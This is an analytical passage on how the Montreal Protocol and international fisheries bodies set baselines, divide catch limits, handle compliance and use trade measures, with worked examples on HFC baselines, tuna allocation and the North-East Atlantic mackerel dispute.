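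Because the baseline years lay in the future, a government that held its industry back before 1995 would have had a lower limit afterwards. The rule therefore gave governments an incentive to let CFC use grow, although the ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per person limited how much they could gain. Governments did not necessarily increase consumption for this reason, since demand for refrigeration was rising in many of these countries anyway.

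The gap between industrial countries and poorer ones, the Article 5 parties, grew from ten years to 14 for CFCs. The ten years were counted from the schedule adopted in London in 1990, under which industrial countries would have stopped using CFCs in 2000. Those countries later brought their date forward to 1996, but the date for Article 5 parties stayed at 2010. For HCFCs, Article 5 parties measure their cuts against their average consumption in 2009 and 2010 and must reach zero in 2030, apart from a small allowance for servicing old equipment.

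### Four baselines for HFCs

The Kigali Amendment divides the parties into four groups and sets no single baseline year, even for industrial countries. Each party's baseline is its average HFC consumption over three years plus a percentage of its HCFC baseline, again to leave room for switching from one chemical to the other.

| Group | Years for average HFC use | Share of HCFC baseline added | First limit | Final limit |
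|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most industrial countries | 2011–2013 | 15% | 90% from 2019 | 15% from 2036 |
| Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | 2011–2013 | 25% | 95% from 2020 | 15% from 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2020–2022 | 65% | 100% from 2024 | 20% from 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states | 2024–2026 | 65% | 100% from 2028 | 15% from 2047 |

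HFC limits are measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent because HFCs damage the climate, not the ozone layer. Suppose a country in China's group consumed an average of 10 million tonnes of HFCs a year from 2020 to 2022 and has an HCFC baseline of 8 million. It adds 65 percent of its HCFC baseline, or 5.2 million, to its average HFC use, which gives it an HFC baseline of 15.2 million. Its first limit equals that baseline and is therefore 52 percent above its recent HFC use. By 2045 its limit falls to about 3 million.

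A country can meet part of its required reduction by changing gases. A tonne of R-410A, a common refrigerant blend in air conditioners, counts as 2,088 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a tonne of HFC-32 counts as 675. Replacing R-410A with HFC-32, tonne for tonne, therefore uses about two-thirds less of the country's limit.

The later baseline years were valuable to India's group. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year when the parties adopted the amendment in 2016. At that rate, setting the baseline four years later would raise average consumption by between 46 and 75 percent. Negotiators could not know whether the growth would last, and the Secretariat reports that consumption in Article 5 parties as a whole began to fall in 2023.

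In 2016, as with CFCs in 1987, all the developing countries' baseline years were still to come. But the rule was no longer uniform, because in Kigali, governments that could not accept a common baseline or timetable got a group of their own. The groups differ mostly in where they start and how fast they cut. Their final limits are close together, at 15 or 20 percent of the baseline.

### Starting the treaty and tightening it

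The Protocol was to take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states or blocs, accounting for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified it by then. Otherwise it would take effect 90 days after both conditions were met. This is the minimum participation clause from the ten-state example, with states weighted by their consumption. Eleven small countries could not have brought the treaty into force, and it was unlikely to take effect without both the United States and the European Community. The United States ratified in April 1988. The Community and several of its members ratified together on 16 December, two weeks before the deadline.

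The parties dropped the weighting for the Kigali Amendment and required 20 ratifications from countries of any size. The treaty already had universal membership by 2016, so they may have worried less about acting alone.

Under Article 2(9), the parties can tighten the treaty through adjustments, which need no new ratifications. They must seek consensus first, but if they fail, a qualified majority can adopt the change. It then binds every party, including those that voted against it, normally six months after the official notice.

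In 1987 an adjustment needed the votes of two-thirds of the parties voting, and those parties had to account for at least half of all the parties' consumption. In 1990 the parties replaced the consumption test. An adjustment now needs two-thirds of all votes, including a majority of the developing countries covered by Article 5 and a majority of the other parties. If 110 developing and 40 industrial countries vote, 100 developing countries can supply two-thirds of the votes, but the adjustment fails unless at least 21 industrial countries also agree. Industrial countries can't impose a faster schedule on developing ones either. Under the old rule, influence would have depended on consumption, so most of it would have passed to developing countries as industrial countries cut their consumption to zero.

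The 1987 text also made the treaty harder to weaken than to strengthen. The 50 percent cut would take effect unless two-thirds of the parties, representing two-thirds of total consumption, voted to stop it. Tightening the limits required support from parties representing only half of total consumption.

An outvoted party can avoid being bound by the decision only by withdrawing from the whole treaty. The Protocol does not allow reservations, which are declarations exempting a state from part of a treaty, and it has no equivalent of the objection procedure found in many fisheries organisations.

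No one knows how well this would work against a determined minority, because the parties have reached their decisions by consensus. According to a July 2026 draft meeting report from the Ozone Secretariat, two candidates for one committee seat might force a vote, which would be the first failure of consensus in the Protocol's 40-year history. The possibility of a vote may have made governments more willing to compromise. They may also have avoided proposals that a large country would reject.

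### Money for developing countries

The original treaty contained only a general promise to help developing countries obtain substitutes and subsidies. The Multilateral Fund, added in 1990, pays what the parties call the agreed incremental costs of compliance. If a refrigerator factory must spend $3 million to stop using CFCs, but would have spent $1 million of this on new machinery anyway, the incremental cost is $2 million. Industrial countries contribute according to the scale for UN dues. Developing and industrial countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that approves projects.

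Article 5 of the treaty acknowledges that developing countries' ability to comply with the limits "will depend upon the effective implementation of the financial co-operation". A developing country that cannot meet its obligations because the funding is inadequate may notify the Secretariat. Nobody may then start non-compliance proceedings against it until the parties have considered its case at their next meeting.

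Governments renew the Fund every three years. For 2024 to 2026 they provided $965 million, according to KT Press, a Rwandan news outlet. IISD's *Ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges* described that package as the largest ever. In November 2026 the Ozone Secretariat confirmed that the parties had agreed in Kigali on $695 million for 2027 to 2029. Of this, $360 million is new money and $335 million is left over from earlier years.

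The Protocol's expert panel had estimated the funding needed for 2027 to 2029 at between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, AllAfrica reported during the talks. The agreed total is 57 percent of the lower figure, and new contributions make up less than 30 percent of that figure. The Secretariat nevertheless called the support adequate. The leftover $335 million suggests that projects had been spending more slowly than planned, which gave contributors some reason to resist a larger sum. But the result also fits Barrett's warning about getting rich countries to keep paying.

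### When a party exceeds its limit

In 1987 the negotiators did not agree on what to do about a party that broke its limit. Article 8 required the parties to settle this at their first meeting, and they adopted the full procedure in 1992.

Compliance checks start with governments' own figures. Each party must report its production, imports and exports to the Secretariat within nine months of the end of the year. If a factory overproduces in January 2024, the other parties may not see it in the data until September 2025.

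The Secretariat compares the figures with the party's limits and asks for an explanation if they don't match. It can then refer the case to the Implementation Committee, which has ten members, two from each of the UN's five regional groups. Another party, or the party having trouble complying, can also bring a case. The WTO says the committee looks for an amicable solution. It usually asks the country for a plan with dates for returning to compliance, and recommends a decision to the full meeting of the parties.

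That meeting can offer money and technical help, issue a caution, or suspend some of the party's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade in controlled chemicals with other parties and its access to the Fund. A government that reports its own failure may get help, which gives it a reason to be honest. The procedure is less effective when a government hides an overshoot or doesn't know about one, since the reported figures will look normal.

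### From a national limit to company allowances

The Protocol lets each government decide how to keep its industry within the national limit. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its rules in August 1988, before the treaty took effect. It applied the treaty's method for countries to companies, giving each one allowances in proportion to its activity in 1986.

The agency used two kinds of allowance to match the treaty's two limits. A company needed both a production allowance and a consumption allowance for each kilogram of CFCs it made, and a consumption allowance for each kilogram it imported. If it exported CFCs to another party, it could reclaim the consumption allowances. The agency weighted all amounts by ozone-depleting potential.

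Suppose a company made 100 tonnes in 1986, exported 30 and imported nothing. Its baseline is 100 tonnes of production and 70 of consumption. At the 50 percent stage it receives allowances for 50 tonnes of production and 35 of consumption. It can make 35 tonnes at first. If it exports 15 of them, it recovers 15 consumption allowances and can make 15 more, which brings it to its production limit of 50. Its consumption is then 50 − 15 = 35 tonnes. The country complies if every company stays within its allowances and the allowances add up to no more than the national limits.

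Companies could sell allowances to one another, so one with cheap substitutes could stop early and sell its remaining allowances. After 1990 the seller lost an extra 1 percent of the amount it sold, so each sale slightly reduced the total. Only five companies made CFCs in the United States in 1986, which kept supervision manageable.

These companies also stood to profit from their free allowances, because the limits made CFCs scarce and raised their price. Congress took back part of this gain with a tax that began in 1990 at $1.37 per pound of CFC-11. The treaty has no equivalent tax, and a country pays nothing for having a large baseline.

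The EPA returned to allowances in 2022, this time for HFCs, some months before the United States ratified the Kigali Amendment. This time it started from a fixed national limit and divided it according to each company's average over its three best years between 2011 and 2019. Companies had their best years at different times, so the averages added up to more than the limit, and the agency scaled them all down by the same proportion. If the averages come to 120 and the limit is 90, each company gets 75 percent of its average.

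## How fisheries negotiations divide an allowable catch

Fisheries negotiators first agree on a total allowable catch (TAC) for a stock and then argue about how to divide it. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments instead agreed on a percentage cut, and the world total followed from it. Because the size of a stock changes, fisheries negotiators have to set a new TAC every year or every few years, and any state that dislikes its share can raise the matter again.

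### From scientific advice to a vessel's quota

The process for mackerel in the north-east Atlantic is typical. Scientists at the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental research body, estimate the size of the stock from surveys and catch records, then publish a recommended maximum catch for the following year. For 2026 it was 174,357 tonnes, according to ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025).

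This advice is not binding. The six coastal states, in whose waters the mackerel spend part of their lives, decide on the TAC. They are the EU (which negotiates as a single party), the Faroe Islands, Greenland, Iceland, Norway and the UK. The North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC), the regional organisation, makes the rules for international waters, where Russian vessels also fish.

Governments can cut down the yearly haggling over the total by agreeing on a formula that turns the scientists' estimate into a TAC. In the *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025), the Faroe Islands, Iceland, Norway and the UK asked ICES to test one for mackerel:

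F = target F × SSB / trigger

F is fishing mortality, a measure of how fast the fleets remove fish. SSB, the spawning stock biomass, is the total weight of adult fish. The formula applies when SSB is below the trigger level, and above it the fleets fish at the target rate. If the target is 0.20, the trigger is 4 million tonnes and SSB is 3 million tonnes, F falls to 0.15. The four governments also asked what would happen if catches exceeded the advice by 10, 20 or 30 percent every year, which suggests they did not expect everyone to keep to it.

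Each state divides its share of the total allowable catch (TAC) among its own vessels. For 2026, Fiskeridirektoratet, Norway's fisheries directorate, proposed setting aside 523 tonnes of mackerel for schemes that help newcomers enter the industry. It would divide the rest among vessel groups in line with resolutions of the Norwegian Fishermen's Association. Boat owners must obey the resulting quotas, but a state that dislikes its share of the TAC can set itself a larger quota.

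### Competing claims to a share

States argue for larger shares on several grounds, and each tends to choose the one that favors it. A state with a long-established fleet cites its past catch. Past catch is easy to count, and dividing the limit by it protects boats that are already fishing, but it also rewards the states that started early.

A state whose waters hold much of the stock argues that the fish are largely its own, a claim negotiators call zonal attachment. The law of the sea partly supports this claim by giving coastal states control over fishing within 200 nautical miles of their shores. A developing country with a small fleet asks for a share that would let its fleet grow, since a share based on past catch would keep it small permanently. Some states also want credit for obeying the rules or contributing to research.

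Several organisations have tried to settle these arguments by adopting a list of criteria. Members of ICCAT, the Atlantic tuna commission, first divided a TAC in 1982, for bluefin tuna, and early shares mostly followed past catch. Developing coastal states grew dissatisfied with this, and ICCAT adopted a list in 2001 and revised it in 2015. The list covers a member's past and present fishing, the state of the stock, the member's needs and circumstances, and its record of following the rules and supplying data. The convention of the western and central Pacific commission, founded in 2004, lists ten criteria.

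Neither list includes weights for its criteria. Suppose state A took 80 percent of the past catch but has only 30 percent of the stock in its waters, and state B has the rest of both. If past catch has a weight of 90 percent and zonal attachment 10 percent, A gets 75 percent of the TAC. With the weights reversed, it gets 35 percent. Any share in between is consistent with a list that contains both criteria, so the governments still have to bargain over the shares, and a longer list gives each of them more arguments to choose from.

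### How five tuna organisations allocate their catch

Seto, Galland and colleagues (2020), in *Resource allocation in transboundary tuna fisheries*, compared the world's five tuna organisations. They traced each organisation's history of allocation, consulted experts, and coded every allocation principle named in the organisations' documents. They sorted these principles into three groups: legitimacy (a historical connection to the fishery), equity (the needs of poorer or more dependent states) and citizenship (good conduct within the organisation). They then calculated how much of each organisation's catch, by weight and by value, was subject to national limits.

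All of the five organisations except the Indian Ocean commission had adopted principles, and each of those four named principles from every group. But none of the five had a system for applying them. Members negotiated the shares directly, and Seto and colleagues concluded that past catch and bargaining power had mostly determined the results. When developing states got special treatment, they were usually exempted from the limits instead of given a share of their own. An exemption lets a small fleet keep fishing, but it gives the state nothing it can rely on later.

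In the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, the allocated stocks made up a larger part of the catch by value than by weight. High prices may encourage overfishing, which forces governments to divide what is left. Scarcity may also come first and drive up the price.

The organisation for southern bluefin tuna had the most settled shares. It manages a single stock, has few members, and since 2011 has set a total allowable catch for three years at a time, which it divides among its members by fixed percentages. These percentages go back to limits that its three founders set themselves in the 1980s. Fixed shares avoid a lot of argument in normal years, although they did not prevent large unreported catches.

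The comparison is better evidence about procedures than about what determines the shares. Seto and colleagues measured how much of the catch governments had allocated, but they relied on the organisations' documents and earlier studies, not a statistical test, to assess how closely each state's share matched its past catch. Still, no organisation could show a calculation that led from its criteria to its shares.

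They recommended that governments negotiate weights for the principles and let a formula produce the shares, which would change with circumstances. One objection is that any government can easily calculate the share each set of weights would give it, so bargaining over weights may turn into bargaining over shares.

### The Indian Ocean talks

Members of the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission have tried to agree on such a formula. In 2009 the EU proposed a system that relied heavily on past catch, and several other members rejected it. In 2010 the commission planned to adopt quotas for yellowfin and bigeye tuna by 2012. It missed that date, and in 2020, after five meetings of a special committee, members still had not agreed on the criteria.

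They had narrowed the disagreement, though. In 2019 a group of coastal states known as the G16 and the EU each proposed a formula. Both included a basic share for every member, special treatment for developing and small island states, and penalties for breaking the rules. The main dispute was over which state should get credit for past catches when a foreign vessel had fished in a coastal state's waters.

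Suppose a European fleet caught 10,000 tonnes of tuna off an African country, under a licence from that country's government. The G16 would credit all 10,000 tonnes to the African country. The EU would leave 9,000 with the state whose flag the vessels flew and transfer the other 1,000 to the African country gradually over ten years.

The two sides also weighted this history differently, with the G16 proposing that it determine 50 percent of the allocation and the EU 85 percent. In the extreme case where foreign vessels had caught all the tuna, and all of it in coastal states' waters, the vessels' home countries would get nothing for their catch history under the G16's formula. Under the EU's formula, they would get 76.5 percent of the total (0.85 × 0.90) after the ten-year transition.

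A consultant simulated what each proposal would give each member, but according to Seto and colleagues this did little to advance the talks. The committee said its meeting was too short. The result also fits the objection to weighted formulas, since members who know what they would get have little reason to discuss principles.

In the meantime, the commission had catch limits but no agreed shares. Skipjack had a single total that anyone could fish until it was used up. For yellowfin, which was overfished, most members had to cut their catch from 2014 levels by an amount that depended on their fishing gear. This amounted to grandfathering, although the members had never accepted past catch as the rule for dividing the catch.

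### Opting out by objection

A state that loses an argument over shares may not have to accept the result, because most fisheries organisations with binding powers have an objection procedure.

In NEAFC, a majority can adopt a measure, and each member then has 50 days to object. If one does, the others get 40 more days to object. The measure does not bind members that object, and if three or more of the six object, it binds none of them. In 2026 the members other than Russia adopted a limit on Russia's mackerel catch and expected to apply it from 28 August despite Russia's objection, according to The Brussels Times' *Russian overfishing triggers sweeping bans on mackerel vessels in EU, UK waters*.

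States might refuse to join an organisation that could outvote them on something as valuable as a catch quota, or might insist on unanimity for every decision. An objection procedure avoids both problems, but it weakens any agreement on shares. In 1995 the organisation for the north-west Atlantic set a total allowable catch of 27,000 tonnes for Greenland halibut and gave the EU 3,400. The EU objected and set itself a quota of 18,630 tonnes. The dispute ended only after Canadian officers seized a Spanish trawler on the high seas, and the settlement gave the EU more than its original 3,400 tonnes.

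The South Pacific's organisation, whose convention took effect in 2012, has a narrower objection procedure. A member may object only if a measure unjustifiably discriminates against it or conflicts with the convention or other international law. It must also adopt an alternative measure with an equivalent effect, and a review panel examines the objection. A state can still challenge its share, but it can't just replace it with a larger one.

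### Fishing days that island states can trade

Eight Pacific island states, known as the Parties to the Nauru Agreement, divide fishing time instead of fish. Much of the world's skipjack tuna comes from their waters, caught mostly by foreign vessels called purse seiners. The eight governments agree on a total number of fishing days per year and split the days among themselves. A vessel must buy days from the state in whose waters it wants to fish, and since 2015 the minimum price has been $8,000 a day.

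The islands can also trade days with one another. Tuna move east towards Kiribati in El Niño years and west towards Papua New Guinea in other years. If vessels want 9,000 days in Kiribati's waters and Kiribati has only 8,000, it can buy 1,000 from a neighbour whose waters the tuna have left. The total stays the same, and nobody has to renegotiate the shares.

According to Seto and colleagues, the days are divided mainly by past fishing, with some account taken of where the fish are and of fairness. Unlike in other tuna fisheries, past fishing is credited mainly to the waters where it took place, as the G16 wanted in the Indian Ocean. The island states therefore keep more of the value of the fish. Together with two similar arrangements, the scheme covered about 54 percent of the catch in the western and central Pacific.

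It works because the islands control access to waters that the foreign fleets need. Nobody has that control on the high seas, and the members of the Pacific commission had not agreed on permanent shares there by 2020. They set temporary limits and specified that these "do not confer the allocation of rights", so that no state could treat a limit as a precedent.

A limit on fishing days also controls the catch less exactly than a limit in tonnes. If better equipment raises a vessel's catch from 30 to 40 tonnes a day, 1,000 days yield 40,000 tonnes instead of 30,000. The governments have to cut the number of days from time to time to keep the catch at the same level.

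### Barents Sea cod

Norway and Russia divide Barents Sea cod through a joint commission that began work in 1976. They keep the same division from year to year and negotiate mainly over the total allowable catch. For 2026 they agreed on 285,000 tonnes, of which Norway got 139,827, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Industry, Commerce and Fisheries' *Norwegian-Russian Fisheries Agreement for 2026* (2025). For 2027 they raised the total to 325,000 tonnes, according to Interfax's *Россия и Норвегия на 14% увеличили квоту на вылов трески*. Fishnews' *Треска и не только* gives Norway's share as 156,997 tonnes.

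These figures reflect the rule. Other countries, including Iceland and EU members, get 14 percent of the cod each year, according to El Balad's *النرويج وروسيا تتوصلان لاتفاق بشأن حصص الصيد في بحر بارنتس لعام 2027*. If Norway and Russia split the other 86 percent equally, each should get 43 percent of any increase. The total rose by 40,000 tonnes and Norway's quota by 17,170, or 42.9 percent of the increase. In both years, Norway's quota is also about 17,000 tonnes larger than an equal split would give it. This constant difference probably comes from quota exchanges and set-asides that the two countries negotiate separately.

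This division has lasted for several reasons. It has only two main parties, and in the fisheries model of Pintassilgo and colleagues, cooperation was most stable between two states. Each party also depends on the other, because many young cod grow up in Russian waters and the adults spawn off Norway. If Russian vessels caught the young fish, both countries would have less to catch later. The 14 percent for others gives potential outsiders a reason to cooperate. Icelandic trawlers fished for cod in an international part of the Barents Sea during the 1990s, and in 1999 Iceland agreed to stop in return for a quota.

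The arrangement has survived the war in Ukraine, though not easily. Norway's fisheries minister said the country's listing of two Russian fishing companies had made the talks for 2026 challenging. The commission met in Istanbul in 2026, its first in-person meeting in several years. Brown (2026), in *The Teetering State of Norwegian-Russian Management Cooperation of Northeast Arctic Cod Stocks*, considered the arrangement's future uncertain as political pressure grew.

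Stable shares have not kept the stock stable. The quota peaked at a million tonnes in 2013, and by 2026 it was at its lowest since 1991. But when the total had to fall, each country knew how much of the cut it would bear. *Norway and Russia Have Reached a Fisheries Agreement for 2027* (Bye, 2026) reported that the increase for 2027 was the first in six years.

### How the mackerel shares fell apart

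The North-East Atlantic mackerel fishery has six coastal states. The EU, Norway and the Faroe Islands once shared most of the catch, but their arrangement broke down around 2010, after mackerel had spread into Icelandic waters and Iceland and the Faroe Islands had both set large quotas of their own. The states' combined quotas have exceeded the scientific advice every year since, as ICES told the negotiators in 2024, according to Baird Maritime's *North-East Atlantic coastal states reach agreement on mackerel, blue whiting and herring*.

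In 2014 the EU, Norway and the Faroe Islands made a new mackerel agreement without Iceland. The EU took 49.3 percent, Norway 22.5 and the Faroe Islands 12.6, which left 15.6 percent for everyone else. The agreement ran until 2020, and since then states have largely set their own quotas, according to Fiskeridirektoratet's *Regulering av fisket etter makrell i 2026* (2025). By then the UK had left the EU and was negotiating for itself. In 2021 Norway claimed 35 percent and the Faroe Islands 19.6 percent.

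Some of the states then made smaller deals. Norway and the UK reached one in 2023, and the Faroe Islands joined them in a three-way deal in June 2024 (IceNews, *Agreement reached for Northeast Atlantic mackerel quotas between Norway, Faroe Islands, UK*, 2024). The EU stayed out. In October 2024 all six coastal states agreed on a total allowable catch of 576,958 tonnes for 2025, in line with the scientific advice, but not on how to share it.

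A year later ICES recommended 174,357 tonnes for 2026, a cut of 70 percent from that TAC. WeAreAquaculture's *Norway, UK, Iceland and Faroe Islands agree to a 48% reduction* described the same advice as a 77 percent cut from the previous year. Both figures can be right if the 77 percent refers to the expected catch, which would then have been about 760,000 tonnes, nearly a third more than the TAC that all six had accepted.

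In November 2025 the EU asked NEAFC to adopt the new advice as its TAC, but most members opposed this, according to the European Commission's *North-East Atlantic fisheries sway over serious disagreements on sustainable fishing* (2025). The UK government opposed it because it thought the coastal states should first agree the total among themselves. On 15 December four of the six coastal states, the Faroe Islands, Iceland, Norway and the UK, agreed a TAC of 299,010 tonnes for 2026, 48 percent below the 2025 figure but 71 percent above the advice.

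The Faroese government said the figure followed ICES's Fmsy principle. Fmsy is the fishing rate that should produce the largest sustainable catch. ICES advised a lower figure because it also recommends fishing below this rate when a stock is depleted.

The four states recorded two sets of shares:

| | Coastal-state share (%) | Net share after transfers (%) | Quota for 2026 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
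| Faroe Islands | 13.35 | 12.00 | 35,881 |
| Iceland | 12.50 | 10.50 | 31,396 |
| Norway | 28.24 | 26.40 | 78,939 |
| UK | 25.36 | 30.55 | 91,348 |
| Total | 79.45 | 79.45 | 237,563 |

(The tonnages are the net shares multiplied by the TAC, so the last column differs from its total by a tonne through rounding.)

The columns of percentages have the same total because the transfers only moved fish among the four. The UK gained 5.19 percentage points from the other three. The package also included arrangements for access to waters, so the UK probably received the extra share in exchange for letting foreign vessels fish in its zone, where mackerel are worth more at some times of year.

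Even without other states' catches, these four quotas together exceeded the scientific advice by 36 percent. The agreement also lets each party carry over unused quota to the next year, up to 10 percent of its annual quota, including from 2025 to 2026. Because the 2025 total was almost twice the 2026 total, a party with 26.4 percent of it could carry over about 15,000 tonnes, enough to raise Norway's 2026 quota by 19 percent.

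### Adding up the claims for 2026

The four parties left 20.55 percent of the TAC, or 61,447 tonnes, for the EU, Greenland and Russia. Russia alone set itself a larger quota of 67,548 tonnes, which the European Commission put at 22.5 percent of the TAC. NEAFC had never agreed on a TAC for 2026, as SeafoodSource pointed out in *North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission continues steps to address Russian mackerel fishing*, but the Commission's percentage fits the four parties' total, of which 67,548 tonnes is 22.6 percent.

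The EU provisionally limited the catch for the first six months of the year to 156,921 tonnes, 90 percent of the scientific advice, and later adopted the 299,010-tonne total. It had little to gain from keeping the lower limit, because the other fleets could catch any mackerel its own vessels left in the sea.

According to the Scottish Government, the six coastal states' quotas add up to 107.5 percent of the TAC. That figure excludes Russia, which is not a coastal state for this stock. Subtracting the four parties' 79.45 percent leaves 28.05 percent for the EU and Greenland combined.

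| | Percent of 299,010 tonnes | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Faroe Islands, Iceland, Norway, UK | 79.45 | 237,563 |
| EU and Greenland (by subtraction) | 28.05 | 83,872 |
| Russia | 22.59 | 67,548 |
| Total | 130.09 | 388,983 |

The claims therefore came to 130 percent of the TAC and 223 percent of the scientific advice. NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026) described the advice for 2027, 352,938 tonnes, as an 11 percent cut. If the cut is measured against the expected catch in 2026, that catch was about 397,000 tonnes, which is close to the sum of the quotas and suggests that these percentages are about right.

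### A total for 2027 without shares

The 2027 advice was also 102 percent higher than the 2026 advice, although the stock had not doubled. According to *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026), by Norway's marine research institute, Havforskningsinstituttet, scientists now estimate that the stock is just above a critical limit, which had a large effect on the recommended catch. If a rule cuts fishing sharply once a stock falls below a threshold, a small change in the estimate near that threshold can change the advice a lot.

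The increase made it easy to agree on the total. Fishnews' *По атлантической скумбрии назначили общую квоту* reports that all six coastal states met in London from 20 to 22 October 2026 and accepted 352,900 tonnes, in line with the advice. They did not agree on shares and said they would resume those talks at the first opportunity. If each state keeps its 2026 percentage, their quotas for 2027 will add up to about 379,000 tonnes, not counting Russia's.

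In November NEAFC adopted the same total by majority vote, against Russia's opposition. Fishnews' *НЕАФК дала рекомендации по промыслу на 2027 год* reported that NEAFC allowed Russia 1,765 tonnes, with penalties for exceeding that limit. This is 0.5 percent of the TAC, the same share as the limit Russia had objected to earlier in the year. Russia had claimed more than 22 percent.

The Faroe Islands nevertheless went on trading quota with Russia. In a deal for 2027, they gave Russia quota for 4,959 tonnes of mackerel, among other fish, in exchange for cod and haddock quota in the Barents Sea, according to Local.fo's *Faroese Barents Sea catch quotas to rise in 2027*. The mackerel is 1.4 percent of the total allowable catch, as it was in 2026. Governments can therefore trade a share of one stock for access to another, which gives them a further reason to protect their shares.

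### Why high claims and moving fish undo the shares

In December 2025 Norway settled for 28.24 percent before transfers, less than the 35 percent it had claimed but well above its 22.5 percent in the 2014 agreement. The Faroe Islands' share rose from 12.6 to 13.35 percent, and Iceland, which had no share in 2014, got 12.5 percent. If the EU now took everything the four parties left, it and the UK would together have only 45.9 percent, down from 49.3 percent in 2014, when the EU's share included the UK's.

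The EU's fishing industry argued that the mackerel deal rewarded states for setting "excessive and inflated quotas", according to Baird Maritime's *Europeche slams new EU mackerel agreement for rewarding overfishing*. A state that overfishes during a dispute gains an advantage over states that hold back, because it has a larger past catch to cite as a claim and starts the next round of talks from a higher figure. The Montreal Protocol's 1986 baseline limited this problem for industrial countries, but the mackerel states have never agreed on a cut-off year, so every season's catch may still count.

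The shares might instead have changed because the fish moved. A state with more fish in its waters than before, as Iceland had after 2007, has a reasonable claim to a larger share, whether or not it has been overfishing. The shares alone can't show how much of each state's gain came from the movement of the fish and how much from its high claims.

In the agreed record, the four parties treated the distribution of the stock as a basis for quota shares and wanted a new report on it every year. Regular updates would let states reopen negotiations over shares whenever the fish moved, but fixed shares would leave some states with many fish in their waters and little quota. The Pacific islands avoid this choice by trading fishing days. The mackerel states also exchange quota and access, but only through separate deals, and they have never agreed on the initial shares that a general trading system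 would need.

Agreements among only some of the states make a full settlement harder. The December 2025 deal applies through 2028 unless its four parties change it, so an agreement among all six would require the four to give up fish they have promised one another. Even if Russia gets nothing, the EU and Greenland's 28.05 percent is 7.5 points more than the 20.55 percent left over. If the four gave up these 7.5 points in proportion to their net shares, Norway would lose 2.5 percentage points and the UK 2.9.

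Governments have the same problem with two other stocks in the region, blue whiting and Atlanto-Scandian herring. In October 2026 the coastal states agreed on total catches for both but not on how to divide them, according to Fishnews' *Лимиты путассу и сельди в Атлантике пока не поделили*. Fishnews' *ИКЕС повысил рекомендации по скумбрии, путассу и сельди* cites a Marine Stewardship Council estimate that over ten years fleets caught about 7.5 million tonnes more mackerel, blue whiting and herring than scientists advised. It also reports that all the region's fisheries for these species have lost the council's sustainability certificate.

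## The record of trade measures against outsiders and overshooting members

In the ten-state model, a trade penalty raised the treaty's membership from four states to all ten. Governments have used such penalties since 1990 to protect the ozone layer and since 1997 to protect tuna. They nearly always combined the penalties with other measures, such as money or a share of the catch, so it is hard to tell how much the penalties achieved.

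### How Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol works

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol restricts trade between parties and non-parties. *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), a review by the OECD, whose members are mainly industrial countries, describes how the parties extended these restrictions from the original chemicals to later ones and to some finished goods. The table adds the two most recent extensions.

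| Goods | Ban on trade with non-parties | From |
|---|---|---|
| Original CFCs and halons | Imports | January 1990 |
| Original CFCs and halons | Exports | January 1993 |
| Listed products containing them | Imports | May 1993 |
| Carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform, other CFCs | Imports and exports | August 1993 |
| HCFCs | Imports and exports | January 2004 |
| HFCs | Imports and exports | January 2033 |

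A party that has not ratified an amendment counts as a non-party for the chemicals the amendment added. In 1997, 163 states had ratified the Protocol, but only 116 had ratified the London Amendment of 1990 and 72 the Copenhagen Amendment of 1992.

To extend the ban to products, the parties first had to agree on a list. It covered vehicle air conditioners, refrigerators and other cooling equipment, non-medical aerosols, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards and pipe covers, and pre-polymers (ingredients for plastic foam). Any party that did not object to the list had to stop importing these goods from non-parties. The parties never made lists for the chemicals they added later, because those chemicals would have been phased out before a product ban could start and the main producers had joined by then.

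A further ban would have covered products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as flash-frozen food and electronics cleaned with CFC solvents. The treaty gave the parties five years to decide whether such a ban was feasible. In 1993 their technical panel reported that traces would be very expensive to detect in some products and impossible to detect in others, including electronics. It thought the cost far outweighed the benefit to the ozone layer, and the parties dropped the idea that year.

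Article 4 also discourages parties from exporting to non-parties the technology for making and using the chemicals. Parties must not give new subsidies, aid, credits or insurance for exports that would help a non-party produce the chemicals. Equipment for recycling or destroying them is exempt.

A non-party can be exempted from the trade bans if it submits data and the parties agree that it is keeping to the limits. This matters most for Taiwan, which cannot join UN treaties. Taiwan adopted the Protocol's limits on its own, and its electronics exporters had good reason to support that decision.

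Other outsiders faced a much harsher schedule than members. A developing country that stayed out could not buy CFCs from parties after 1992, while one that joined could import them until 2010.

### What the bans were for

According to the OECD, the trade measures were meant to get every country to join and to stop factories from moving to countries that didn't. Some negotiators later remembered wider membership as the main purpose, while others saw it as a side-effect of rules they had written to stop relocation.

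The same ban can serve both aims. Suppose a company closes a CFC plant in Europe and builds a new one in a non-party. Without Article 4, it could ship the CFCs, or refrigerators containing them, back to Europe. With Article 4, it can sell only to other non-parties. By 1997 there were 24 non-parties, with about 120 million people in total, so the plant would have had few customers.

The OECD found very few documented cases of a company relocating to escape the limits. The bans may have deterred such moves, but once nearly every country had joined, few countries outside the treaty remained for companies to move to.

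### Who joined because of them

The OECD, relying partly on a 1996 book by the trade researcher Duncan Brack, considered South Korea perhaps the most important example. South Korea produced 36 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used in 1989 and 52 percent in 1990, and could probably have become self-sufficient, so a ban on importing them was not much of a threat. But its electronics exports were worth $13.5 billion in 1989, and Article 4 put its main markets in the United States and Europe at risk. South Korea joined the Protocol in 1992.

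Electronics were a leading example of goods made with CFCs but not containing them. South Korea joined before the parties had decided against banning such goods, so it may have responded to a threat that the parties found a year later they could not carry out.

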